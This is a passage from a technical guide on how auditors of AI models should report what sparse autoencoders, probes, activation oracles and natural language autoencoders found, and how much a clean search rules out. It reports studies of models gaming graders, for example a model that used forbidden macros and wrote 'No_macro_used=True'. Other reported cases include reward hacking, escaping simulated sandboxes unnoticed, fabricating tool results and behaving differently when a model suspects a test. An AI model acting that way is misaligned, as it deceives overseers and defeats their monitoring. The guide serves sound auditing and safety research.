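Very large activations also distort which features researchers choose to study. Researchers often rank features by how much the model's predictions worsen when they set a feature to zero. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 top-ranked features had no match in an SAE trained with another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. This happens because an SAE can build the dominant direction from many different combinations of features, and each training run learns a different one. The result is compatible with Gerasimov and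 colleagues' findings because only about 1% of features behave this way, but they are concentrated at the top of the ranking.

The share of features that recur across seeds can depend heavily on the layer and the sparsity rule. In Pythia-1.4B, only 8% of the top 50 features recurred at a middle layer, but 96% did at the final layer, where the dominant direction held much less of the variance. In GPT-2, adding a penalty on feature strengths to a TopK SAE raised the share that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9% and barely changed the reconstruction error.

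Delisle and Tan also address the problem directly by removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Auditors who use a ready-made SAE can instead exclude from the ranking any feature that points partly along the dominant direction. Some published SAEs barely have the problem, partly because their makers rescaled the activations or removed extreme ones.

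A good fit for the whole dictionary is also weak evidence about the few features an auditor has examined. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained an SAE on GPT-2 that explained 99.7% of the variance, but the fifteen features the paper interpreted explained only 31%.

### Comparing an SAE with random directions

If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found a model's real concepts, it should perform clearly better than one made of random directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

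The researchers first tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each activation had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of 3,200 features, and the researchers gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them common ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while the other three recovered almost none. An SAE can therefore recover the true features, but its explained variance doesn't show whether it has. SAEs are most likely to miss rare features, which is a serious weakness in a search for rare misbehaviour.

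The researchers then compared ordinary SAEs on real activations with versions whose features had to stay at or near random starting directions:

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from feature labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

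These results are weaker evidence against SAEs than they seem, and Korznikov and colleagues present them as a criticism of the tests rather than a rejection of SAEs. The best restricted version could rotate each direction by up to about 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning. When the researchers froze the directions, explained variance fell to 0.58, and the score for changing facts fell to around 0.6. But the frozen version still matched an ordinary SAE at detecting concepts in some settings, since a few of the tens of thousands of random features will fit almost any concept by chance. An auditor should therefore say how many features they searched to find the one they report.

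### How far to trust a feature's label

Because an SAE has too many features for people to label by hand, one language model usually writes the labels and another scores them. Kim and colleagues point out that language models are then checking each other's work with no correct answer to compare against. They also cite evidence that language models can coordinate to produce deceptive labels, so an auditor should name the models that wrote and scored its labels.

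In a common scoring method, the scorer sees a label and a passage with some words marked, and judges whether the marked words fit the label. Some passages activate the feature and others are decoys. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 stored scoring runs for 500 GPT-2 features. The language models used as scorers had a balanced accuracy of 0.838, which is the average of their accuracy on real passages and on decoys. A simple rule based only on the number of marked words, without the label, reached 0.969.

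The rule worked because decoys carried 3.6 marks on average, compared with 1.9 for real passages. Chen had supplied the number of marks the decoys carried, but a version of the rule without that information still reached 0.905. When Chen rebuilt the test so that the number of marks no longer distinguished decoys from real passages, the counting rule did no better than chance. The accuracy of the one original scorer that Chen could rerun barely changed, so that scorer was probably not relying on the marks. Chen does not claim that published rankings of SAEs are wrong. But a high score on the original test isn't good evidence for a label, because a method that ignores the label can score even higher.

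A better check is to swap in a wrong label and score it again. In one test, Chen had a model use a feature's label to predict how strongly the feature would respond to each word. The predictions had an average correlation with the real responses of 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled labels. Auditors can report both numbers for the features they rely on, and include some of the texts behind each label so that readers can judge it.

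### Testing whether the model uses what the tool found

Despite these problems, SAE features can lead to correct findings. For example, when the "missing attachment" feature in Claude Opus 4.8 was active, anyone could check the conversation and see that the image was absent. Researchers have also used SAE features to identify misleading cues that classifiers had learned. In such cases, evidence outside the SAE can confirm the finding.

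When there is no such evidence, an auditor can intervene on the model. Ablation removes a feature, usually by setting its strength to zero. Patching replaces its strength with the value from a different input. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation, and works for probes as well as SAEs. If the model's behaviour changes as predicted, the auditor has evidence that the model uses the feature, or at least that the feature can influence the model.

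Delisle and Tan ran a patching test on grammar, swapping the values of five features to make a model switch between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed. The test succeeded only if swapping the same features also left the verb unchanged when a different noun changed. In Gemma-2-2B, which very large activations hardly affect, it succeeded 64–65% of the time. In Pythia-1.4B, it never succeeded with features from the distorted ranking, but it succeeded 31.9% of the time after they corrected the ranking.

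Munigety found that a feature can contribute to a behaviour without being necessary for it. GPT-2 completed sentences of the form "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Removing a feature for one name weakened the model's preference for that name, but removing fifteen such features at once left the model correct on 98% of prompts. The features that responded most selectively to one name tended to have less effect. When Munigety changed the wording or names, the features still responded but influenced the answer less. The study tested only one small model on one narrow task, but it suggests that auditors should repeat causal tests on inputs like those in the audit.

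Probes can also detect information without identifying a direction that influences the model's behaviour. In Jayabahu's game, the probe trained on allies and rivals identified the flag perfectly, but steering the Gemma model along the probe's direction made at most 2 in 1,000 answers truthful. Stronger steering changed many answers in another model. A failed steering test therefore doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the information, since the steering may have been too weak or applied at the wrong layer.

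The details of an intervention can also affect its result. When Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2's features by setting them to zero, about 5% of the top 50 recurred across seeds, compared with 83% when they replaced each active feature's strength with another value it normally takes. An auditor should report the replacement value and try the same intervention on a random direction of equal size, since any large enough disturbance can change a model's answers.

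### What to list for each tool

| | Probe | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Model version, layer and token positions | Model version, layer and any tokens left out |
| Training data | Where the examples came from, who or what labelled them, and whether prompts told the model to lie | The text, how much of it there was, and how closely it resembles the audited inputs |
| Settings | The threshold and how the auditor chose it; whether one probe served every condition | Dictionary size, sparsity rule, seed, and treatment of very large activations |
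| Fit | AUROC for each kind of case separately, with uninstructed lies on their own | Explained variance with and without the dominant direction; how much the model's predictions worsen when the reconstruction replaces the activation |
| Other explanations | Results where the property and the instruction disagree, and on honest text that resembles deception | Results for random directions; label scores with the right and the wrong label |
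| Selection | How many probes, layers and thresholds the auditor tried | How many features the auditor searched, and how they ranked them |
| Repeatability | Results for both a fixed and a retrained probe | How many SAEs with other seeds contain the feature |
| Causal test | The size of the push, its effect, and the effect of a random direction | The replacement value, its effect, and the effect of changing unrelated features |

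Few auditors will be able to fill in every cell. Many use an SAE that the developer or another group trained, and may not know its seed or training text. They should write "not known" or "not tested" rather than leave a cell blank, because a reader who sees a blank will probably assume that the auditor checked and found no problem.

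## Stating what tools that describe activations in words assume

Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe activations in ordinary sentences. These are easier to follow than a probe's score or a list of features, but a fluent sentence can be wrong, and readers can't tell from its wording how likely that is. Both tools are themselves language models, so they can write plausible text about things that the activation doesn't contain.

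### How an activation oracle learns to answer questions

Researchers train an oracle on questions with known answers. In an example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asks the model to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. Researchers take activations from the conversation, ask the oracle how the assistant engages the user, and train it to answer that the assistant presents paradoxes. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) reports that Adam Karvonen and others trained the oracles they released on about a million constructed examples. In some of these examples, the oracle had to predict the words around an activation.

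An oracle is usually a copy of the audited model with a small set of extra weights. Its prompt contains the layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and the auditor's question. At each placeholder, the software adds an activation from the audited model to the oracle's own activation:

new activation = r + s‖r‖ × h/‖h‖

Here r is the oracle's own activation, h is the audited model's, ‖ ‖ means length, and s is normally 1. The formula rescales h to the length of r, so the oracle receives only the direction of h. In the study by Torrielli and colleagues, the oracle received ten activations at a time, all from one layer.

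An auditor who uses an oracle assumes that what the oracle learned from questions with known answers carries over to questions whose answers are unknown, such as whether a model has a hidden goal. The oracle can also guess a plausible answer from the question instead of the activation, for example when an auditor asks whether the model thinks a user is Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings shifted their oracles' scores by as much as 10% in either direction. When they asked one oracle why a model had given a certain answer about bypassing electronic locks, its answer was a made-up reason involving memorable brand names. Their training recipe was minimal, which probably made both problems worse.

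Asking the question in more than one way helps. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked an oracle whether a model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", asked again with the options swapped, and averaged the results. Averaging would largely cancel out a preference for whichever option came last.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested released oracles on safety tasks in *Current activation oracles are hard to use on safety-relevant tasks*. According to Torrielli and colleagues' account of the study, about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. Jakkli and colleagues also warned that an oracle can answer by reconstructing the text near the activation, which the auditor can already read. They therefore called for a comparison with an oracle that receives no activations. If that oracle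 does equally well, the activations contributed nothing to the answers.

### How much confidence to place in an oracle's answer

An oracle's answer comes with no measure of confidence, so Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways to add one. They used models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The word appeared nowhere in the text, so the oracle could identify it reliably only from the activations. They used 20 possible words and ran 6,000 trials of each method on each of four oracles.

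| Method | How the auditor measures confidence | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written number | Ask the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 | 0.404–0.531 | 0.562–0.783 |
| Fixed labels | Measure the probability it gives to "very high" among five labels | 0.635–0.813 | 0.069–0.425 |
| Answer probability | Multiply the probabilities of the tokens in the answer | 0.666–0.905 | 0.037–0.255 |
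| Agreement | Ask 20 times with some randomness, and take the share that give the commonest answer | 0.724–0.887 | 0.057–0.177 |
| Forced choice | Score each of the 20 possible words as the answer | 0.922–0.959 | 0.078–0.131 |

AUROC here measures how well a method's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If an oracle is right on 60% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, the gap for those answers is 0.2.

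The confidence scores that the oracles wrote did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. One oracle wrote "100" on almost every trial. Another wrote 100% for both a right and a wrong answer about a model hiding the word "blue", while the agreement method gave the right answer 75% and the wrong one 10%.

The oracles were also more accurate with forced choice, picking the right word in 53–65% of trials, compared with 22–43% when they wrote a single free answer. In free text, they can give generic words such as "secret" and "password" instead of the right one.

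Based on these results, Torrielli and colleagues recommend that auditors use forced choice when they can list the possible answers, and otherwise ask the question twenty times and report the level of agreement. The amount of randomness in the answers affects how well agreement matches accuracy, and five secret words with known answers were enough to tune that randomness. With more labelled examples, a rescaled answer probability works about as well and needs only one answer.

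An auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal has neither a list of possible answers nor labelled examples. Torrielli and colleagues suggest that such an auditor use the confidence scores to decide which answers to check by hand first. Forced choice also has the drawback that it always selects one of the candidates, even if the model has no secret, so an auditor who uses it should also run it on a model without a secret. All four oracles in the study were trained with the same recipe, so other oracles may behave differently.

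*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) discards answers that don't recur often enough. Readers of an audit that does this need to know how many answers the auditor discarded.

### How an NLA learns to describe activations

An NLA can learn from activations whose meaning nobody knows, but it needs some help to start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarise what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the NLA's first model to write these summaries from activations, and its second model to rebuild activations from the summaries. After this stage, the first model wrote its own descriptions and received this reward:

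reward = −‖activation − rebuilt activation‖²

The reward is highest when the squared error is smallest. The finished NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

This doesn't guarantee a true description. Suppose an activation is (0.6, 0.8) and comes from a passage about Korean royal records that names no king. One description wrongly says the passage names King Jungjong, and the second model turns it into (0.8, 0.6). The squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. Another description correctly says the passage is about history, and the second model turns it into (1, 0), for an error of 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80. The false description earns the higher reward because the king it wrongly mentions is still related to the passage's subject.

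A description can also get much of the reward by repeating the input text, which gives the auditor no new information. Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA that read twelve neighbouring activations at once, and its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. They then trained a model to rebuild activations from the last twelve tokens of the text alone. It explained 64% of the variance, compared with about 80% for the NLA.

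Even mostly false descriptions can support a good reconstruction. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B where Claude wrote deliberately false summaries for the starting stage. The resulting NLA explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for one that started with ordinary summaries, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. The false summaries usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have been enough for much of the reconstruction. Training does, however, remove words that don't help the reconstruction. In another run, the researchers ended every starting summary with a call to destroy Carthage, and the sentence disappeared within 100 steps.

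The two models may come to share a private code. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that, in an artificial setting where researchers knew the truth, pairs of models consistently developed false wording that the reconstruction depended on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their own NLAs for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which is good evidence that the exact wording doesn't hide a code. It is weaker evidence against false statements that the second model has learned to use, because a false statement keeps its meaning when it is paraphrased or translated.

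### How often the descriptions are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs made false claims about the input text at a "substantial" rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. For their Claude Opus 4.6 NLA, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64% of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details.

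The rates for open models look worse. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined four NLAs that Anthropic released and found that the source text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the NLAs' claims. When they trained NLAs themselves, such claims became more common as the reconstruction improved. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave three other names.

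These rates are hard to compare because the studies used different models and judges. Lek and colleagues also count a claim as unsupported if the text neither states nor implies it. Such a claim could still correctly describe something the model was thinking, and finding unstated thoughts is the reason to use an NLA. An auditor should therefore report contradicted and unsupported claims separately. Neither figure measures how often an NLA is wrong about the model's thinking, because checking claims against a text can't show what the model was thinking.

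Descriptions with many false claims can still carry useful information. Given only a description from one of the same four NLAs, a language model picked the true continuation of the text from ten options 97–99% of the time. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) advises readers to look for themes rather than rely on single claims. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

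Rewarding true claims during training reduces the number of false ones. Bazzani and Mossing ended training with 50 extra steps in which Claude Opus 4.8 scored each description for accuracy. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, but the NLA became worse at detecting concepts they had artificially added to activations. When they penalised false claims throughout training, the descriptions became vague. One description of a notice about a Korean language programme began "Academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation". Vague descriptions contain fewer errors but tell an auditor less, so a low rate of false claims means little without sample descriptions.

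### Reading another layer or training for longer

An NLA can also miss information because of the layer it reads. Bazzani and Mossing added concepts to Qwen3-8B's activations at layer 12 and found that their NLA mentioned these concepts more reliably when it read layer 12 or 18 than when it read layer 24, the layer it was trained on. A version that read 28 layers at once detected the concepts better and did about as well or better on the other tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly found that, in a model with an implanted motive, NLAs for a layer just before the middle mentioned the motive, while NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only some of the habits it produced.

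The length of training matters too. Bazzani and Mossing built three tests to resemble audit tasks:

- For hidden knowledge, the NLA's descriptions had to reveal a blogger's age, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. Qwen3-8B almost always guessed these more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text.
- For misleading hints, the researchers showed Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the right option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. A judge used the NLA's description to decide whether the square had caused a wrong answer.
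- For fabrication, Qwen had to complete clerical tasks with a broken tool, and the researchers kept cases in which it invented a result. The judge looked for signs in the descriptions that Qwen knew the result was false.

Bazzani and Mossing did not use the fabrication test to compare NLAs because its results varied so much between random seeds. On the other tests, scores rose sharply in the first 100 training steps. Over the next 400, the scores for misleading hints and bloggers' ages stayed flat, while scores fell on the test for the period of a book and on a test of whether descriptions mentioned a plausible method behind a maths answer. The reconstruction kept improving throughout.

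Bazzani and Mossing suggest that longer training replaces some information that auditors want with information that is more useful for rebuilding the activation. The scores may instead be flat because the activations contain little more on those subjects. Either way, explained variance is a poor guide to how well an NLA will work in an audit. An auditor should report how long the NLA was trained and how that version performed on tasks like those in the audit.

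### Comparing the tool with the transcript alone

Auditors often want to know why a model behaved as it did. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reading activations helps answer that question. The researchers first collected unexpected behaviours and found prompt changes that affected them. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 replies when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in one of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

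They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked how likely the change was to affect the behaviour. In some runs, Opus could also query one of three tools up to five times. The AUROC over 1,294 proposed changes was:

| What Opus could use | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 |
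| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 |

None of the tools helped. They didn't improve GPT-5.5's score either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 when it used the NLA.

The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated the causal link between them for only three of the 479 changes that affected the behaviour. The NLA also made Opus more likely to predict that a change would have no effect. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on changes that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't.

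Most of the behaviours in this test were simple, and anyone able to query the model could have tried the changes directly. In real audits, auditors more often want to know what a model believed, but claims about beliefs often imply a cause, as Karvonen and colleagues point out in a summary of their work. A report that a model thought it was allowed to bypass a restriction is reassuring only if the model would have left the restriction alone had it not thought so. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims from these tools as "suggestive evidence", and note that most case studies in developers' system cards lack a comparison with the transcript alone.

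An auditor can make that comparison with little extra work. Before anyone looks at the tool's output, a second person or a language model reads the transcript and writes down what they think happened and why. The auditor can then report what the tool added.

### What the tools have found in real audits

The strongest published case concerns an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLA's descriptions referred to the eventual language long before the reply began. In one transcript, Russian appeared in the descriptions before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. This led the researchers to suspect the training data. There they found prompts translated into English alongside replies still in the original language, which is evidence that doesn't depend on the NLA.

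Other findings are harder to confirm. Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that forbade macros, and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code. The NLA's descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model's output never mentioned. The code alone is suspicious. The descriptions add evidence about the motive, but nobody can check it directly.

Anthropic also reports that NLA descriptions showed signs of evaluation awareness in 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. When researchers made test prompts more realistic, the rate tended to fall, as it should if the NLA is detecting real awareness. But a transcript counted toward the 26% if any one of fifty descriptions showed awareness, so the figure doesn't measure how strongly the model suspected a test, and reading more tokens could raise it. On a test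 of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, the NLA descriptions showed awareness less often than the model's own written reasoning did.

The tools may also have contributed less than these cases suggest. Karvonen and colleagues described four behaviours from the original NLA paper, including the language switching, to two older Claude models and asked for the five most likely causes. In every case, the cause the NLA had pointed to was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. But a list of guesses doesn't show which one is right, and the NLA may have helped the researchers choose.

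Anthropic tries to confirm NLA outputs by independent methods before fully trusting them. It warns that these outputs may also include made-up claims about a model's reasoning, which are harder to check than made-up details of a text. Outside auditors, who can run fewer follow-up checks, have at least as much reason to be cautious.

### What to disclose

An auditor who relies on an activation oracle or an NLA should state:

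- which layer and token positions the tool read, and whether the auditor tried others;
- what text or questions the tool learned from, who or what wrote any starting summaries, and how long training lasted;
- how many training seeds the auditor compared, how many answers or descriptions they sampled for each activation, and how often these agreed;
- for an oracle, the exact questions, the results with other wordings and without activations, and how the auditor measured confidence;
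- the rate of false claims on text like that in the audit, who or what judged them, and how the judge treated claims that the text neither supported nor contradicted;
- what a reader concluded from the transcript alone, and what evidence outside the tool supports the finding.

An auditor who uses a ready-made NLA may be unable to retrain it with other seeds, and should disclose this if so. The auditor can still measure how often the NLA makes false claims about the text, using only a sample of its descriptions and the transcripts they came from.

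## Stating what the search covered and what finding nothing means

Even an accurate tool can find only what is in the material the auditor gives it. This limit matters most for a null result, where the auditor did not find the behaviour they looked for. An auditor could report "We found no deception" after searching a million conversations or after spending an afternoon trying fifty prompts.

Developers can misjudge what a search of their own records covered. In July 2026, Anthropic looked for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which they believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, they discovered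 a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

### The dimensions of coverage

| Dimension | What the auditor should state | What a gap could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | Which layers each tool read, and how many the model has | A secret word that is clearest at an early layer |
| Word positions | Which tokens the tool read, how the auditor chose them, and whether the tool averaged several together | A thought that appears only at the start of a reply |
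| Prompts | How many there were, where they came from, and how many were rewordings of one another | Behaviour that needs a rare trigger |
| Languages | The languages of the prompts and replies | Behaviour that appears only in Korean |
| Tools and settings | System prompt, safety filters, web access, other software, and the randomness of replies | Actions that the model takes only when it can reach the internet |
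| Behaviours | Everything the auditor looked for, including searches that found nothing | Misbehaviour that the auditor did not think of |
| Output read | The shares of the tool's output that people read, that a model read and that nobody read | Evidence that the tool produced but nobody saw |

The last row is easy to overlook. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those, and the rest got only the cruder first scan. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A reader told only that it covered 481 million transcripts would overestimate how closely most of them were examined.

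What a search excluded matters as much as how much it covered. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests a new model by giving it the start of real ChatGPT conversations and having it write the next reply. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations, but left out business accounts, temporary chats, the coding product Codex and any conversation with an attached file. They say their estimates best represent this filtered traffic. Finding nothing in it would therefore be weak evidence about a model that writes code for companies.

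The auditor should also explain what each percentage is a percentage of. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment meant to restrict what they can do. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, gives the results for a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts it carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm. That figure leaves out refusals, which made up 64% of the model's test runs. If the model refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs in the weakest one. Both figures are useful, since the first measures how often the model succeeds when it tries to escape and the second also accounts for how often it refuses.

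### How much a clean sample rules out

Suppose a model misbehaves on a share p of prompts, and an auditor picks n prompts at random. Each prompt has a chance of 1 − p of producing a clean reply, so the chance that all n replies are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is therefore:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a trigger occurs in 1 prompt in 10,000, an auditor who tests 2,000 prompts has about an 82% chance (0.9999²⁰⁰⁰) of missing it.

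The same formula gives an upper bound on the rate after a clean sample. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

95% upper bound ≈ 3/n

If the behaviour never appears in 2,000 prompts, the 95% upper bound on its rate is 0.15%. If the true rate were higher, a sample of that size would show no instances less than 5% of the time. The chance that the rate is below 0.15% is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how likely the behaviour was before the test.

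| Clean prompts | Upper bound on the rate | Chance of meeting a 1-in-10,000 trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | Over 99.9% |

Whether a bound is low enough depends on how people will use the model. A rate of 0.15% across a million daily conversations would mean 1,500 cases a day.

What "never" means also depends on the sample size. AISI tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. Zero cases in 100 inputs would still be consistent with a true rate of 3%, so the two models might not differ, whereas zero cases in 10,000 would be good evidence that they do.

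Before the test begins, an auditor can choose the smallest rate worth detecting. Williams and colleagues did this for one OpenAI model, predicting that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more. By the 3/n rule, ruling out that rate takes around 100,000 conversations without the behaviour, which is probably more than an outside auditor with a query limit and a few days can run.

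These calculations assume that the auditor recognises every case in the sample. If the auditor's check catches only 60% of cases, the bound becomes 3/(0.6n), so finding no cases in 2,000 prompts is consistent with a rate of up to 0.25%. AISI similarly describes its counts of cheating by models as lower bounds, because the program that looks for cheating may miss some.

### When the prompts are not independent

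The 3/n rule fails if the prompts are too similar. Suppose the 2,000 prompts are 20 scenarios, each reworded 100 times. If the wording makes no difference to the model, the auditor has really run 20 trials, and the upper bound is about 14%. In less extreme cases, statisticians use an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of prompts in each group, and r is the correlation between results within a group, from 0 to 1. With a correlation of only 0.1, 2,000 prompts in groups of 100 are equivalent to 183 independent prompts, which gives a bound of about 1.6%. Repeating the same question adds no information if the replies have no randomness.

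Activations from the same transcript are also related. If an auditor samples 50 tokens from each of 1,000 transcripts, the number of transcripts is a safer basis than the 50,000 activations for a bound on how many transcripts contain the behaviour. The auditor can still miss the behaviour in a transcript that contains it. If the behaviour shows up at 50 of a transcript's 5,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 tokens will include at least one of those only about 40% of the time.

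The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test. OpenAI's simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", a way of gaming its training reward, in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations. The rate after release was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the predicted rate. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product, which a larger sample would not have fixed. Most of their other forecasts were within a factor of two to five.

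An auditor who deliberately searches for failures shouldn't use the 3/n rule to estimate how common they are in ordinary use. Finding no lies on 500 prompts designed to provoke them may well be more reassuring than finding none on 500 ordinary prompts, but the rule doesn't measure how much more.

### How averaging hides some things and reveals others

Running an NLA on every token of a long transcript takes too much compute. An auditor can cover more text by averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and having the NLA describe the average. Bazzani and Mossing tested how the number of tokens averaged, called the pooling width, affects what an NLA reveals.

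In the models with a secret word, NLA descriptions mentioned the word far more often at the start of the model's reply than anywhere else. The descriptions revealed the word less often as the pooling width grew.

By contrast, when the model invented a result after a tool failed, widening the window helped at first, because descriptions from anywhere in the invented passage were about equally likely to indicate that the model had made something up. Widening it beyond the passage hurt. The researchers centred each window near the end of the invented value and sampled 48 descriptions of the average.

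Suppose an auditor averages over a window of 16 tokens, and the content unrelated to their question behaves like independent random noise. Averaging reduces the noise to a quarter of its size (1/√16). A signal at just one token falls to a sixteenth of its strength, so it becomes four times weaker relative to the noise, while a signal at all 16 tokens keeps its full strength and becomes four times stronger.

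An auditor who averages activations should report the pooling width and, if possible, results for at least two widths. Results also depend on training. When Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA on a mixture of widths up to 256 tokens, it recovered the secret word more often from wide windows. In the fabrication test, the researchers knew where the invented passage was, but an auditor who doesn't know this will often place a window across the edge of a passage and may benefit less from averaging.

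### When the model recognises the test

A clean test result is evidence about ordinary use only if the model behaves similarly in both settings. If a model behaves well because it recognises the test, every prompt in the sample has the same flaw, and adding more prompts of the same kind doesn't correct it.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of cases in one pre-release test, 凤凰网 reports, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. An auditor who finds nothing in such a test can't assume that the result carries over to ordinary use, though the figure doesn't show that the model was sure it was being tested or that it behaved differently in those cases.

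A cautious auditor could recalculate the bound using only the trials where the model showed no suspicion of a test. If a model considered the possibility of a test in 96% of 2,000 clean trials, 80 trials would remain, and the upper bound would rise from 0.15% to nearly 4%. Even this bound may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats a model's stated suspicion that it is being tested as only a rough guide. It compares how often Beam states this suspicion in safety tests and in real traffic. A much higher rate in the tests would suggest that they look artificial.

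In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the choice of questions changed a model's score by up to 0.08. These results show that models can tell the difference when asked, but not how often they think about it unprompted.

Readers most need to know how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. A model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks its actions have no real consequences. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking shortcuts fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment was quick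 and used a single task, but an auditor could easily run a similar one.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of the direction or size of this effect in Mythos 5.2. Anthropic did report that in 43% of its audit transcripts, the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a choice it made. That figure isn't comparable with AISI's 96%, which counts cases where the model merely considered the possibility. An auditor should state which kind of awareness they measured, how often it occurred in tests and in ordinary use, and how much the behaviour changed when they made the test more or less obvious.

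Sometimes an auditor should conclude that its test shows very little. Apollo Research tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. According to Anthropic's system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the models often said they were being tested. Apollo therefore didn't believe it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Reporting only "no egregious misalignment found" would have been accurate, but far more reassuring than Apollo thought the evidence justified.

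More realistic prompts can reduce the problem. In OpenAI's simulations, models showed test awareness about as often as in real traffic. Outside auditors rarely have a developer's private logs, but Williams and colleagues found that WildChat, a public dataset of conversations, still gave informative, though weaker, predictions.

### Whether a list of gaps is worth writing

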